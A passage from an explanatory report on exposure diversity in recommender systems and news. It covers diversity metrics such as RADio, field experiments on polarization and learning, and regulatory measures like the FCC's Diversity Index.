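In the first version, quality depended on the user's tastes. In the second, every item had the same quality, so only variety mattered. The number of different items the service recommended rose 12-fold with the first version and almost 16-fold with the second, but the service's own diversity score rose by only 12.1% and 14.6%. The researchers describe the result as a trade-off between diversity and relevance, as measured by clicks. A recommender can show people many more items without a matching increase in what they use.

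The Chinese video app Kuaishou got a more encouraging result with a system designed to find interests that its usual recommender had overlooked. *ConAlign* (2026) reports a test on 10% of the app's traffic. One measure counted the categories in which a person had given enough positive feedback over seven days, so it reflected people's responses as well as what the app showed them. Diversity improved significantly, and daily users rose by 0.069%. Measures of immediate use, such as viewing time, rose or showed no significant change.

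The shopping app Dewu added a source of unfamiliar products to its recommendations for 10% of users, based on interests that a language model had inferred from their searches. According to *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), two measures of novelty rose by 4.62% and 4.85%, but two measures of diversity rose by only 0.21% and 0.23%. Click rates increased slightly.

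People seem less interested in variety that ignores their tastes. A small case study in *WatchLens* (2026) used 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. Next to each video, some people saw suggestions from the same category and others saw suggestions drawn evenly from all five. People shown suggestions from the same category watched for longer. Those shown the mix returned to the main feed more often but were about as likely to leave the platform.

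These results are compatible, because Kuaishou and Dewu looked for unfamiliar things a particular person might like, while the varied suggestions in the case study took no account of taste. Zielnicki and colleagues' simulation is consistent with this, since random recommendations reduced Netflix viewing by 16% and hardly made it more varied. Companies may also be more willing to publish successful tests than failures, so the published gains could be larger than a typical attempt would achieve.

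The main limitation for policy is that the added variety was in categories of video, products and cultural activities. This is weak evidence about whether a supporter of one party would open an article arguing for another.

A gentler approach is to leave the recommendations alone and change how the service presents them. The evidence that this works is weak. Claussen and colleagues showed 1,413 German internet users a mock news page on which the fourth article was labelled as the editor's choice, as "Recommended for you" or not at all. The labels made no detectable difference to what people clicked. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2017 test on Blendle, a Dutch news platform, in which explaining why the service had recommended an article did not lead people to open more articles. Neither test was designed to promote variety, so a label such as "another view on this story" might work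 better. But the results give little reason to expect that a label will do as much as moving an article up the page.

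## How much variety is enough, and of what kind

A diversity index can't determine which articles a company should move up the page for the sake of variety, or how often. A reader could raise their effective number of categories from 2 to 3 equally well by adding court reports, horoscopes or hoaxes. A count also doesn't show how much variety is enough. Helberger mentions a survey for the Dutch media authority in which people used an average of five news titles a day from three suppliers, but whether five is enough depends on what the variety is for.

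### Three views of one person's feed

Helberger and colleagues describe three reasons for wanting varied exposure, each based on a different idea of democracy. To see how they differ, suppose a resident of the invented town uses the Courier's app mostly for football. This week the council votes on a new tax on rented homes, and the app has room for ten articles.

*Individual autonomy.* People know their own interests, and a recommender serves them badly if it hides things they would want. Ten football articles are acceptable if the resident knows what else is available and can easily change the settings. Helberger and colleagues suggest judging the feed by whether users are satisfied, know their options and use the controls. They also suggest session length and likes, which are weaker evidence because they show little about options people never saw.

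In the deliberative view, citizens should hear one another's reasons and be willing to change their minds. A resident considering a tax therefore needs the arguments for and against it, preferably in articles that respond to each other. Two angry columns from opposite sides would add variety but not much deliberation. Possible measures include how often people engage with opposing views and how often each side refers to the other's arguments.

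*Adversarial democracy.* Powerful groups tend to dominate public debate, and a balanced selection of the usual voices preserves their dominance. The feed should favour people who are usually left out, such as tenants who expect their landlords to pass the tax on to them. The benchmarks are the visibility of minority and controversial views and, eventually, greater political participation.

A feed with ten football articles could satisfy the first view but not the other two. Adding one article by each of the council's main parties might satisfy a supporter of deliberation, but an adversarial democrat would object that the feed still left out the tenants.

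Helberger and colleagues don't choose between these views. They suggest that commercial services are more likely to serve autonomy and, to some extent, deliberation, while public service and non-profit media could take on the adversarial role. This division of work is sensible, but it only helps people who use both kinds of media. A resident who gets all her news from the Courier's app still wouldn't hear from the tenants.

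Helberger's four conceptions of exposure diversity from 2011 largely fit the same scheme. One is personal autonomy. Two others, comparing different views on a topic and using outlets that host a wide public debate, suit deliberation. She also considered promoting outlets that people usually overlook, which is closer to the adversarial view. The fourth, serendipity, or coming across things by chance, has no direct counterpart and could serve any of the three views.

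### In proportion or in equal parts

People who agree that a feed should cover the views in their society can still disagree about how much room to give each one. A proportional standard gives each view room according to its support, while an equal standard gives them all the same amount. Van Cuilenburg called these standards reflection and openness, respectively, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues cite him on the conflict between them. Three hard cases show where each standard works.

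Suppose five parties won 40, 30, 20, 8 and 2% of the vote, and the Courier's app recommends 100 articles about them. The smallest party gets two articles under a proportional standard and 20 under an equal one. Two articles may be too few for voters to find out what a new party stands for, so a proportional standard tends to preserve the result of the last election. But an equal standard gives parties more coverage if they split. If the largest party split in two, there would be six parties, and its two halves would get about 33 articles between them instead of 20.

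Suppose 10% of residents believe that the town's tap water contains a sedative, and laboratory tests show that it doesn't. A proportional standard would require 10 of every 100 articles on the subject to say that the water is drugged, and an equal standard would require 50. Neither is defensible, because both treat a factual question as a matter of opinion. The app can report that people believe the claim, and why, without presenting it as a credible alternative to the test results. Someone therefore has to separate factual questions from contested ones before calculating shares. This filter should apply to claims rather than speakers, since a party that is wrong about the water may have a reasonable position on the rent tax.

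Suppose a religious group makes up 1% of a town's population, and its neighbours have begun attacking its shops. A proportional standard would give the group's members one article in a hundred, though they are the main witnesses to the attacks. Giving equal room to the group and its attackers would be worse, since it would treat the attacks as one side of a debate. The case for giving members more room depends on the harm they face and on what only they can report, which their share of the population doesn't measure.

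The proportional standard works best for showing people what their fellow citizens think, and the equal standard works best for comparing arguments before a decision. The same app may need both in the same week, along with a filter for factual accuracy and a judgement about who is in danger.

### Five measures of a news feed

Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, who included computer scientists, communication scholars and lawyers, tried to turn such standards into numbers in *Recommenders with a mission* (2020). They proposed five normative diversity metrics based on four models of democracy that Helberger had set out in 2019. Three of the models, the liberal, deliberative and critical, correspond roughly to the views above. The fourth, the participatory model, holds that citizens have a duty to take part in public life and that the media should equip them for it.

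- *Calibration* compares the feed with the person's reading history, by topic or by how difficult the articles are to read.
- *Fragmentation* measures how far different people's feeds cover different news events.
- *Activation* measures how emotional the recommended articles are, on the theory that emotion moves people to act.
- *Representation* compares the shares of different viewpoints in the feed with a chosen target.
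- *Alternative voices* measures the presence of people from minority or marginalised groups.

This is what each model calls for, with "low" and "high" referring to the amount of divergence:

| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration by topic | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration by complexity | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
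| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Proportional | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

An inverse target gives the most space to the least common views. The liberal and participatory models require opposite results on two of the six rows, so no recommender can satisfy both. Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider no model inherently better and leave the choice to each media company.

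The original formulas were hard to compare because activation ran from −1 to 1, calibration had no upper limit, and only fragmentation accounted for the order of the articles. In *RADio*, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022) therefore rewrote all five as Jensen-Shannon divergences, which measure how much two sets of shares differ. They also weighted each article by 1 divided by its rank, because people are less likely to see items further down a list.

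Suppose a feed has five articles about the largest party on a council, three about the second largest and two about the smallest. If the parties hold 50, 30 and 20% of the seats, the feed matches the council exactly and the divergence is 0. But if the articles appear in that order, the largest party has the top five places, and weighting by position changes the shares to 78, 15 and 7% and the divergence to 0.06. Weighting is a real improvement on counting articles, though it relies on assumed rather than measured attention.

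The original measure of alternative voices was a ratio that showed whether minorities got more or less room in the feed than in the available articles. The divergence that replaced it shows how much the two differ, but not in which direction. Suppose 10% of the people mentioned in the available articles belong to minorities. A feed that mentions none of them scores about 0.05, and so does a feed in which they make up 30% of mentions. An editor who followed the critical model and looked for a high score could mistake a feed that left minorities out for a good one.

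### What a score of 0.03 means

Suppose the seats again divide 50, 30 and 20%, while the parties get 70, 20 and 10% of the party mentions in a resident's feed. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. RADio reports the square root, which is 0.18.

The score changes with the target, even though the feed stays the same:

| Target for the three parties | Divergence | Square root |
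|---|---|---|
| The Courier's own articles, if their mentions also divide 70, 20 and 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Seats: 50, 30 and 20% | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Equal room: a third each | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Inverse of seats: 19, 32 and 48% | 0.22 | 0.47 |

A score of 0.03 therefore shows that the parties' shares of mentions in this feed were fairly close to their shares of seats. It doesn't show which party got more than its share, because a feed that gave the largest party 30% of mentions, the next 40% and the smallest 30% would also score 0.03. It also doesn't show that the coverage was fair, since a party may get 70% of mentions because it is running the council or because its leader is on trial.

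Chance can also distort the divergence when there are few mentions, as it does with short records of clicks. If an app picked ten mentions at random in proportion to the seats, the divergence would average about 0.045, so a score of 0.03 from ten mentions is no evidence that the feed departs from the seat shares. With 100 mentions, the average would be only about 0.004, and a score of 0.03 would be strong evidence that it does.

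Chance may also help to explain why a random selection outscored four recommenders in a test on real data. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *RADio*, applied the metrics to recommendations based on October and November 2019 records from MSN News, Microsoft's news service. The random selection had the highest divergence on every metric. On representation, it scored 0.26, while four recommenders that used neural networks scored between 0.12 and 0.14. By the critical model's standard, the random selection therefore looked best on representation and alternative voices, although it had no preference for overlooked people or opinions. The researchers declined to conclude that a random recommender suits critical values.

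### Frames and other recent tests

Party names are a crude guide to viewpoints, since two articles can mention the same party but express very different views. Some researchers therefore study frames, the angles from which articles present their subjects. An article about the rent tax might frame it as a matter of economics, fairness or law.

Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, used software to assign each article one of 15 frames. They then added a setting to a recommender that could favour frames similar to those a person had clicked before, or different ones. They tested it on past records from the Brazilian media company Globo (about 65,000 articles) and the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet* (about 21,000). These are the results without the frame setting and with the strongest push towards different frames:

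| | Brazil, without | Brazil, with | Denmark, without | Denmark, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the frames in the person's history | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Divergence from the frames in all articles | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Chance of ranking a clicked article above an unclicked one | 78% | 67% | 61% | 56% |

In Brazil, the strongest push also gave each person an average of 1.8 frames that were missing from their history, but it made the recommender much worse at predicting clicks. In Denmark, people got only 0.2 new frames each, mainly because their histories already contained an average of 11.8 of the 15, compared with 3.8 in Brazil. A milder push worked better in Denmark, raising the divergence from people's histories to 0.67 while lowering the prediction score by about two percentage points.

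The Danish results also show that a high divergence score does not necessarily mean variety. The frames in the feed diverged most from those in all articles, at 0.74, when the recommender favoured frames that people had already clicked. Dattawad and colleagues generally treat more divergence as an improvement but acknowledge that this depends on the goal.

*D-RDW* (2025) uses RADio to test another recommender on the *Ekstra Bladet* data. It sets a target value for each metric, so a recommender does well by coming close to the target instead of by scoring high or low. This is a better approach because researchers have to state what they want. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) applies RADio's metrics to the frames of articles that a system shortlists before ranking them, and so leaves out the rank weights. It also redefines "alternative voices" as the difference between those frames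 and the ones in the user's history, so its scores for alternative voices do not measure anything about minorities and are not comparable with RADio's.

*Informfully Recommenders* (2025) provides software that calculates the five metrics and older ones such as the Gini coefficient. Reporting both kinds is useful because they can give different results. When Slokom and colleagues added unfamiliar categories to users' histories before training recommenders on news and books, calibration consistently improved for some algorithms, but results for coverage and the Gini coefficient were mixed.

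### When the labels are wrong

All these scores depend on software that labels thousands of articles, and the labels are often wrong. The frame classifier that Dattawad and colleagues used was right 67% of the time on American news and 53% of the time on a set of 300 Portuguese articles. It did particularly badly on morality, fairness and quality of life, yet quality of life was the frame it assigned most often in the Brazilian data (28% of articles), and morality was the one it assigned most often in the Danish data (33%). This makes it hard to know how much real variety the recommender added.

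Random labelling errors make a one-sided feed look more balanced than it is. Suppose the available articles are evenly divided between supporters and opponents of the rent tax, but 90% of those in a resident's feed support it. The divergence is 0.15. If the software mislabels one in five articles from each side, the feed appears to be 74% in favour, and the divergence falls to 0.04. Systematic errors can make a balanced feed look one-sided, for example if the software fails to recognise the name of one party.

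Minority status is even harder to measure. In the MSN News test, the software counted a person as a minority voice if it could not link their name to a Wikipedia page. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call this largely oversimplified, since it would count an unknown bank manager as a minority voice but not a famous leader of a persecuted group. More accurate labels would be dangerous in another way, because a database of which people in the news belong to a persecuted group would be useful to its attackers. Even a correct label shows only that an article mentioned someone, not whether it quoted them or let others insult them.

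### Who sets the target, and can there be a threshold?

The usual target for representation is the mix of viewpoints in the articles available to the recommender. The company already has this data, and comparing recommendations against it shows whether the recommender changed the mix. But the comparison can't detect bias in the articles themselves, so the Courier gets a perfect score in the table above for repeating its own emphasis. Dattawad and colleagues prefer this target partly because giving every frame equal space would impose a normative stance. Using the publisher's mix also imposes one, since it treats the editors' choices as the standard.

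Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest taking the target from outside the company, such as from competitors' coverage or the distribution of parties in government. Each outside target favours some groups over others. Competitors may have the same gaps in their coverage, seats favour the parties that won the last election, and opinion polls favour whoever is popular at the moment. It therefore seems safer for a company to publish its score against several targets and explain which one it aims for, so that readers and rivals can dispute the choice.

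A threshold, such as a rule that no feed may diverge from the seats by more than 0.05, is much harder to defend. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say they did not design RADio to provide one. One problem with a threshold is that scores depend on technical choices that have nothing to do with democracy, so a company could pass or fail because of how it categorizes topics. When the researchers divided broad topics such as sport into narrower ones such as American football and baseball, the average divergence from people's reading histories rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8, although the recommendations had not changed.

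A low divergence score can also hide an omission that a rule is meant to prevent. Suppose a fringe party holds 2% of the seats, and a feed never mentions it but covers the other parties in exact proportion to their seats. The divergence is only 0.01, lower than the 0.03 in the earlier example. Any threshold loose enough to allow for ordinary news would also permit this omission.

A simpler minimum would be easier to justify. For example, the Courier could promise that in the month before an election, every user's top ten will include at least one article about each party's programme. People could still dispute which parties qualify, but they could understand the promise, check it and see whom it protects. Divergence scores would still help the company spot changes, such as a new version of the recommender that doubles the distance between parties' shares of the feed and their shares of seats.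 This requires consistent labels and enough articles, but not a universal figure for "diverse enough".

Even a well-chosen target usually applies to what a service shows, not to what people consume. Calibration uses reading histories, but only as the standard for judging the recommendations. The frame study used past records, so no reader in Brazil or Denmark saw the more varied lists. In the town, a resident's feed could split its party coverage 50, 30 and 20%, matching the seats, while she opens only articles about the largest party. The feed's divergence would be 0, but the divergence of what she opened would be 0.31. The same formula works for both, so a company that records which articles people open could report both figures.

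## Whether more varied consumption does people or democracy good

Getting people to open more varied content achieves little unless this has benefits. Supporters of exposure diversity have claimed that varied consumption helps people learn more, dislike their opponents less, hold more moderate opinions, participate more in politics, discover culture they enjoy and be more satisfied.

Some of these benefits can occur without the others. Suppose a resident of the invented town who has read only the Courier starts reading the Herald too. She learns that the council overpaid a builder, and begins to see why people vote for the other party. Her opinions stay the same, but she is no longer sure who is to blame for the overpayment, so she skips the council meeting where she had planned to complain. She has gained knowledge and tolerance, but she is no more moderate and participates less.

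Comparing people who read widely with people who don't can't show what variety causes, because curious people may read more widely and also know more for other reasons. The best evidence comes from experiments that change what randomly chosen people consume. In a 2013 review, Prior called the evidence that partisan messages change attitudes or behaviour "mixed at best". Researchers have since run much larger field experiments.

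### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested an unusually large change in what people watched. In 2020 they recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel, who watched an average of 14 hours of its prime-time programmes a week. They offered 304 of them $15 an hour to watch its more liberal rival CNN instead, and made no offer to the other 459, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. They used weekly quizzes about CNN's programmes to check that people had watched, according to Lempinen (2022) in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*.

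People in the paid group watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week for four weeks, or about 23 hours each, and earned nearly $350 each for it. If CNN replaced Fox hour for hour, a typical viewer's effective number of channels rose from 1 to 1.9.

Compared with the others, the paid viewers became more supportive of voting by mail and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent ballots. They rated Donald Trump and other Republicans lower, and were more likely to agree that Fox would not cover a mistake by Trump. But they remained conservative: their attitudes to policing and climate change hardly changed, and they didn't trust Joe Biden any more than before.

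Broockman and Kalla's explanation is that partisan channels leave out facts as well as adding opinions. That month, Fox told its viewers almost nothing about how much higher COVID-19 infection rates were in the United States than in other countries, while CNN covered the pandemic intensively. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of their 2025 paper, reports that participants learned substantially about the topics CNN covered and became more moderate in their attitudes on them.

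This is good evidence that people can learn things from a second source that their first one left out. It is weaker evidence that variety makes people moderate in general, because the viewers moved towards the emphasis of the channel they were paid to watch. For example, they came to see Fox's main issues as less important, which isn't the same as correcting a mistake. Nobody paid CNN viewers to watch Fox. The researchers said they would have done that if a Democrat had been president, because they expected each channel to hide its own side's failings.

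Two months after the payments stopped, most people had stopped watching CNN, and their opinions had almost completely returned to where they started.

### Smaller changes on social media

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021) tested a cheaper change than paying people $350 to watch the news. Levy randomly assigned Facebook users to be offered subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets, up to four conservative ones, or none. The first survey was completed by 37,494 people, and 17,635 answered another about two months later. People visited the websites of outlets they had been offered, including those they disagreed with. Seeing news from the other side made them less hostile to the opposing party but didn't change their political opinions.

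Researchers often measure affective polarization, or dislike across party lines, with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The measure is the gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the other one. Levy's experiment narrowed this gap by about one point, or 0.03 standard deviations, which is enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 51st percentile.

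Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, changed the feed itself. They worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, which had no power to block the results. From late September to late December 2020, Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feeds of randomly chosen users. The experiment covered 23,377 people, including a control group whose feeds stayed the same:

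| Source of the posts people saw | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing ("cross-cutting") | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The average feed's effective number across these three categories rose from 2.5 to nearly 3, the most variety possible by this measure. Yet the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and views of the candidates.

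The change was smaller than it looks in percentages. People with the changed feed saw about 71 posts a day from opposing sources, compared with 55 for the control group. For the median American user, only about 7% of posts were about politics. At that rate, the 16 extra posts would include about one political post a day. Nyhan and colleagues point out that Facebook is a small part of what most people see and hear, and that opinions are hard to shift during a heated election.

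For some measures, the result doesn't rule out an effect as small as Levy's. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Their test for affective polarization was more sensitive, though, and could probably have detected a change of 0.03 among the participants.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new ranking systems against the platforms' own, using a browser extension to alter what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Taken together, the five reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on a feeling thermometer. The gap between Americans' warmth toward their own party and toward the other has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction would undo about two and a half years of growth.

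The system closest to exposure diversity added posts from 95 reliable news sources with a range of political leanings, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. It reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, but it increased both the amount and the variety of news people saw, so either could be responsible. Another system replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, and its effect wasn't statistically significant. The estimates for all five systems were in the same direction, which makes it less likely that the results were due to chance.

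*Backfire.* Some people worry that opposing views harden opinions, and in at least one experiment they did. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes that experiment, by Bail and colleagues, in which conservatives on Twitter became more extreme after a bot reshared messages from the other side. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) contrasts this result with an experiment in which opposing views on fictional social media profiles reduced polarization on specific issues. In Ghana, researchers randomly assigned commuter minibuses to play live talk radio from a pro-government, pro-opposition or neutral station, or no radio. Broadcasts from the passengers' own side didn't polarize them, and broadcasts from the other side made them more moderate.

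More varied exposure can backfire, but that doesn't seem to be the usual result. The form of exposure may matter, since a stream of messages from political opponents is a different experience from an hour of news.

### More news or more varied news

People can learn from additional news even if it isn't varied. Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. The accounts were mainstream, non-partisan news accounts for some participants and covered subjects such as cooking, cinema or art for the others.

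The news followers learned more about current affairs, but the gain was only about one extra correct quiz answer for every eight people. They also got better at telling true stories from false ones, mostly because they recognised more of the true ones, and their trust in the news rose slightly. Their feelings about political parties didn't change. The gains were larger among people who had also turned on notifications, but they chose to do so and may have been keener to learn.

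Stray and colleagues found no gain in news knowledge from any of their systems, including the one that added news. This is hard to reconcile with the gain Altay and colleagues found, but the notifications may have helped, and Altay and colleagues asked about events from the previous two weeks. Scrolling through many article previews can also make people think they know more than they do, as happened in two earlier experiments cited in *Scrolling to wisdom*, one on artificial sweeteners and one on genetically modified food. Altay and colleagues' participants, by contrast, learned a little without feeling better informed.

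The field experiments differ in what they changed and for how long:

| Who took part | What changed | For how long | Main result | Tested after it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox viewers | 5.8 hours of CNN a week | Four weeks | Learning; lower ratings of Republicans | Yes, and opinions had returned after two months |
| Levy's Facebook users | Offer of up to four opposing outlets | About two months | Slightly less hostility; same opinions | No |
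| Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook users | A third fewer like-minded posts | Three months | No measurable change in attitudes | No |
| Stray and colleagues' added-news group | Up to 15% news in desktop feeds | Several months | Slightly less polarization; no gain in knowledge | No |
| Altay and colleagues' news followers | Two news accounts | Two weeks | Slightly more knowledge and trust | No |

The clearest evidence that varied consumption teaches people something comes from the largest change in what people consumed. There is evidence that much smaller changes reduce hostility, but the effect is tiny. Only the CNN experiment checked what happened after people returned to their old habits, so there is little reason to expect a short campaign to have lasting effects. Stray and colleagues suggest that a permanent change to a feed might sustain a small effect.

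The long-term benefits of varied consumption may remain unproven even if they exist, because it is hard to test whether the effects of repeated exposure add up. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) examined how the effects of partisan news build up and fade. In one experiment, which began with 7,385 people, some read a Fox News article against legalising marijuana and others read about grocery shopping. The Fox article moved opinions by about 0.13 standard deviations, a borderline result, and the estimate was almost the same a week later. But the researchers concluded that testing for a cumulative effect would take an unrealistically large sample.

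These experiments also change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. According to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), such experiments cannot show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. People might pass on what they had read, and politicians might write different posts if angry ones no longer reached as many people. These effects could make the benefits larger or smaller than the experiments suggest.

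### Does hearing both sides keep people at home?

Varied consumption may affect knowledge and participation in opposite ways. *Media Diversity Policies for the Public* used surveys that questioned the same Americans five times during the 2008 presidential campaign. Heavy use of both liberal and conservative outlets was associated with greater political knowledge but less participation.

The American political scientist Diana Mutz has given two reasons why disagreement might have this effect. People who hear good arguments on both sides can become ambivalent, which makes it hard for them to campaign for either side. People whose friends disagree with each other may also stay out of politics to avoid offending anyone. The second reason applies much less to media than to conversation, because a resident can read the Herald in private without upsetting a friend who reads the Courier.

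The 2008 surveys can't establish that variety reduced participation. They followed the same people over time, which helps, but those people chose their own media. Being undecided could lead someone to consult both sides and also to avoid canvassing for either. Altay and colleagues' randomised trial comes closer to a causal test, although it added news without adding opposing views. It found no significant effect on people's interest in politics or their confidence that they understood it, and it didn't measure whether they took part.

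A fall in participation isn't always a loss. If a resident stays away from a town meeting because she has realised she was about to accuse the wrong person, the town may be better off. But if people who read widely stop voting, elections will give more weight to those who read only one side and keep voting. Anyone who promotes variety for the sake of democracy should therefore measure participation as well as knowledge.

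### Music, films and customers who stay

In culture, the benefits of variety are more personal, and companies have a commercial interest in them. Anderson and colleagues found that Spotify users with more varied listening were more likely to keep using the service and to switch from a free to a paid account. Zielnicki and colleagues cite that work and treat viewing diversity at Netflix, along with total viewing, as a strong proxy for the value of recommendations to the company.

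A correlation like this can appear even if variety has no effect on whether people stay. Suppose a music service has 500 enthusiasts, 80% of whom listen widely, and 500 casual listeners, 20% of whom do. Suppose also that 90% of the enthusiasts and 60% of the casual listeners stay for another year, regardless of how widely they listen.

| | Listen widely | Listen narrowly |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 400, of whom 360 stay | 100, of whom 90 stay |
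| Casual listeners | 100, of whom 60 stay | 400, of whom 240 stay |
| Share who stay | 84% | 66% |

People who listen to a wide variety of music are 18 percentage points more likely to remain customers, but persuading a casual listener to try jazz might not make them more likely to stay. Planning to stay could also lead people to listen more widely, since it gives them more reason to explore.

Experiments don't consistently show that variety itself keeps people using a service. Personalized recommendations increased use of Spotify's podcast shelf and the German news site but made each person's consumption less varied. Kuaishou's system for finding neglected interests raised both variety and the number of daily users, but the gain in users may have come from better matches to people's interests rather than from variety. A cleaner test would give people lists that were equally appealing but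 differed in variety, then track who cancelled.

More varied political content can make a platform slightly less appealing to users. Stray and colleagues' participants reported slightly worse experiences when the extension added news (0.068 standard deviations) or posts that challenged political stereotypes (0.064). The American Economic Association's *The Facebook filter bubble* (2021) reports that in Levy's experiment, people offered opposing outlets used Facebook less than people offered outlets they agreed with. Use doesn't always fall, however. Across Stray and colleagues' five systems, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, but time on X rose by 0.32.

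Evidence that variety helps people discover things they enjoy is somewhat better. Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg followed people who took up music streaming and found that new subscribers returned to the average new discovery less often than before, but played their best discoveries more. Trying many unfamiliar songs seems to have produced more misses and a few better favourites. An average satisfaction score could easily miss this benefit, because most of the songs a person tries will be disappointing. The subscribers chose to take up streaming, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would be.

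### What unchanged attitudes leave open

The experiments are evidence that a more varied feed does not quickly cure polarization. They are much weaker evidence against the argument that variety informs people, because information and attitudes are different outcomes. If a resident reads the best case for the rent tax and still opposes it, an attitude survey would show no effect, even though the resident now knows what the tax would pay for. The eight sets of attitudes in Nyhan and colleagues' main results did not include a general test of knowledge about public affairs.

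Counting moderation as a benefit also assumes that people's original views were too extreme. That may be true of many partisans, but it isn't true of someone who firmly believes that attacks on a minority's shops are wrong. The argument that varied consumption makes people more knowledgeable doesn't depend on this assumption. The CNN experiment provides some evidence for it, but Stray and colleagues' trial found no gain in news knowledge, which is a reason not to assume that every varied feed will teach people something.

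Averages can also hide benefits that depend on a few well-placed readers, such as the councillor who recovered the town's money from the overpaid builder.

The argument for giving speakers fair access to audiences doesn't depend on whether they persuade anyone. A candidate who gets a fair hearing and loses has not been wronged, and a tenants' group can be entitled to a chance to reach readers who then disagree with it. The relevant evidence is on whether willing readers get to see what a speaker has to say. Levy found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets they disagreed with, even when they had subscribed to those outlets. The outlets could reasonably complain even if their posts would not have changed any votes.

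## What regulators measure and require

Public bodies have measured what is on offer far more than what people consume. Laws that use audience data mostly do so to judge whether one company has become too powerful. Newer rules deal with prominence, meaning how easily people notice something on a screen.

| Instrument | What it looks at | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US Diversity Index (2003) | Outlets available, weighted by how much people use each medium | Limits on owning several local outlets, which a court sent back |
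| German 30% presumption | Television viewing | The company may not add channels |
| Ofcom's plurality framework | News available, news consumed and its likely influence | Advice to the minister who rules on media mergers |
| Norwegian media diversity accounts | Providers, content and use | Evidence for media policy, but no automatic consequence |
| EU rule on European works | Titles available, and their prominence | Video services must reach 30% |
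| European Media Freedom Act | Mainly the effect of mergers on pluralism | States must assess the mergers |
| Digital Services Act | Risks to pluralism from very large platforms | Platforms must reduce the risks |
| Media Pluralism Monitor | Mainly legal safeguards and market shares | A risk score for each country |
| German draft treaty (2026) | Prominence in feeds | Selected providers would get at least one recommendation in five |
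| British proposals (2026) | Prominence in feeds and search results | Voluntary action first, then possibly a law |

### The American index that left out audiences

In 2003 the FCC wanted to let one company own newspapers, television stations and radio stations in the same area, but only where people would still have enough other sources of news. It adapted the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) to measure this in each local market.

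The FCC (2003) based its Diversity Index on a Nielsen survey of what 3,136 people used for local news. It used the answers to weight each medium: 33.8% for broadcast television, 28.8% for newspapers, 24.9% for radio and 12.5% for the internet. The FCC then divided each medium's weight equally among its outlets, added up the shares of outlets with the same owner, squared each owner's total and summed the squares. A score under 1,000 meant a market was unconcentrated, and a score of 1,800 or more meant it was highly concentrated. The FCC's example, "Anytown, USA", had 39 outlets and scored 738.

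The FCC's method was flawed because it used audience data to compare newspapers with television but gave every newspaper an equal share. If the FCC had applied it to the Courier's town, where newspapers are the only medium, each of the ten papers would have got 10%. The squares of those shares add up to 1,000, which is only just "moderately concentrated". Shares based on readers would have given 91² + 9 × 1², or 8,290, more than four times the threshold for "highly concentrated".

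This produced strange results in real markets too. New York had 23 television stations, so each got 4.3% of television's weight, or about 1.5% of the whole market. Dutchess Community College, which owned one of these stations, therefore got more weight than the New York Times Company, which got 1.4% for a daily newspaper and a radio station.

In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court found such results from the index absurd. The FCC had argued that people's present choice of outlet is a poor guide to their future choices, and that measuring the audience for news would force officials to decide which programmes were news. The court replied that the FCC had itself relied on present behaviour when it weighted the media. The court added that the FCC had avoided classifying programmes by asking people where they got their local news, and could have asked the same about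 individual outlets.

The judges also found that the FCC had treated cable television and the internet inconsistently. It left out cable because cable provided little independent local news, but counted the internet, where most local news came from the websites of newspapers and stations already in the index. In Anytown, the company that supplied dial-up internet access accounted for 10.2% of the market, while the owner of a single television station accounted for 4.2%. The judges found, too, that the ownership limits didn't follow from the scores. In markets with five television stations, the limits allowed a company to combine a newspaper, one television station and several radio stations, which raised the average score by 393 points, but not a newspaper and two television stations, which raised it by 376.

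The court did not object to the HHI as a starting point. Its main complaint about the equal shares was that the FCC had not used enough audience data, although the case is often remembered as a defeat for measuring diversity. The court told the FCC to justify the limits or change them, but the FCC eventually gave up its index. In 2017 the FCC repealed its main restrictions on owning different kinds of media in the same area, and the Supreme Court upheld the repeal in 2021.

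### Germany's 30% of viewing

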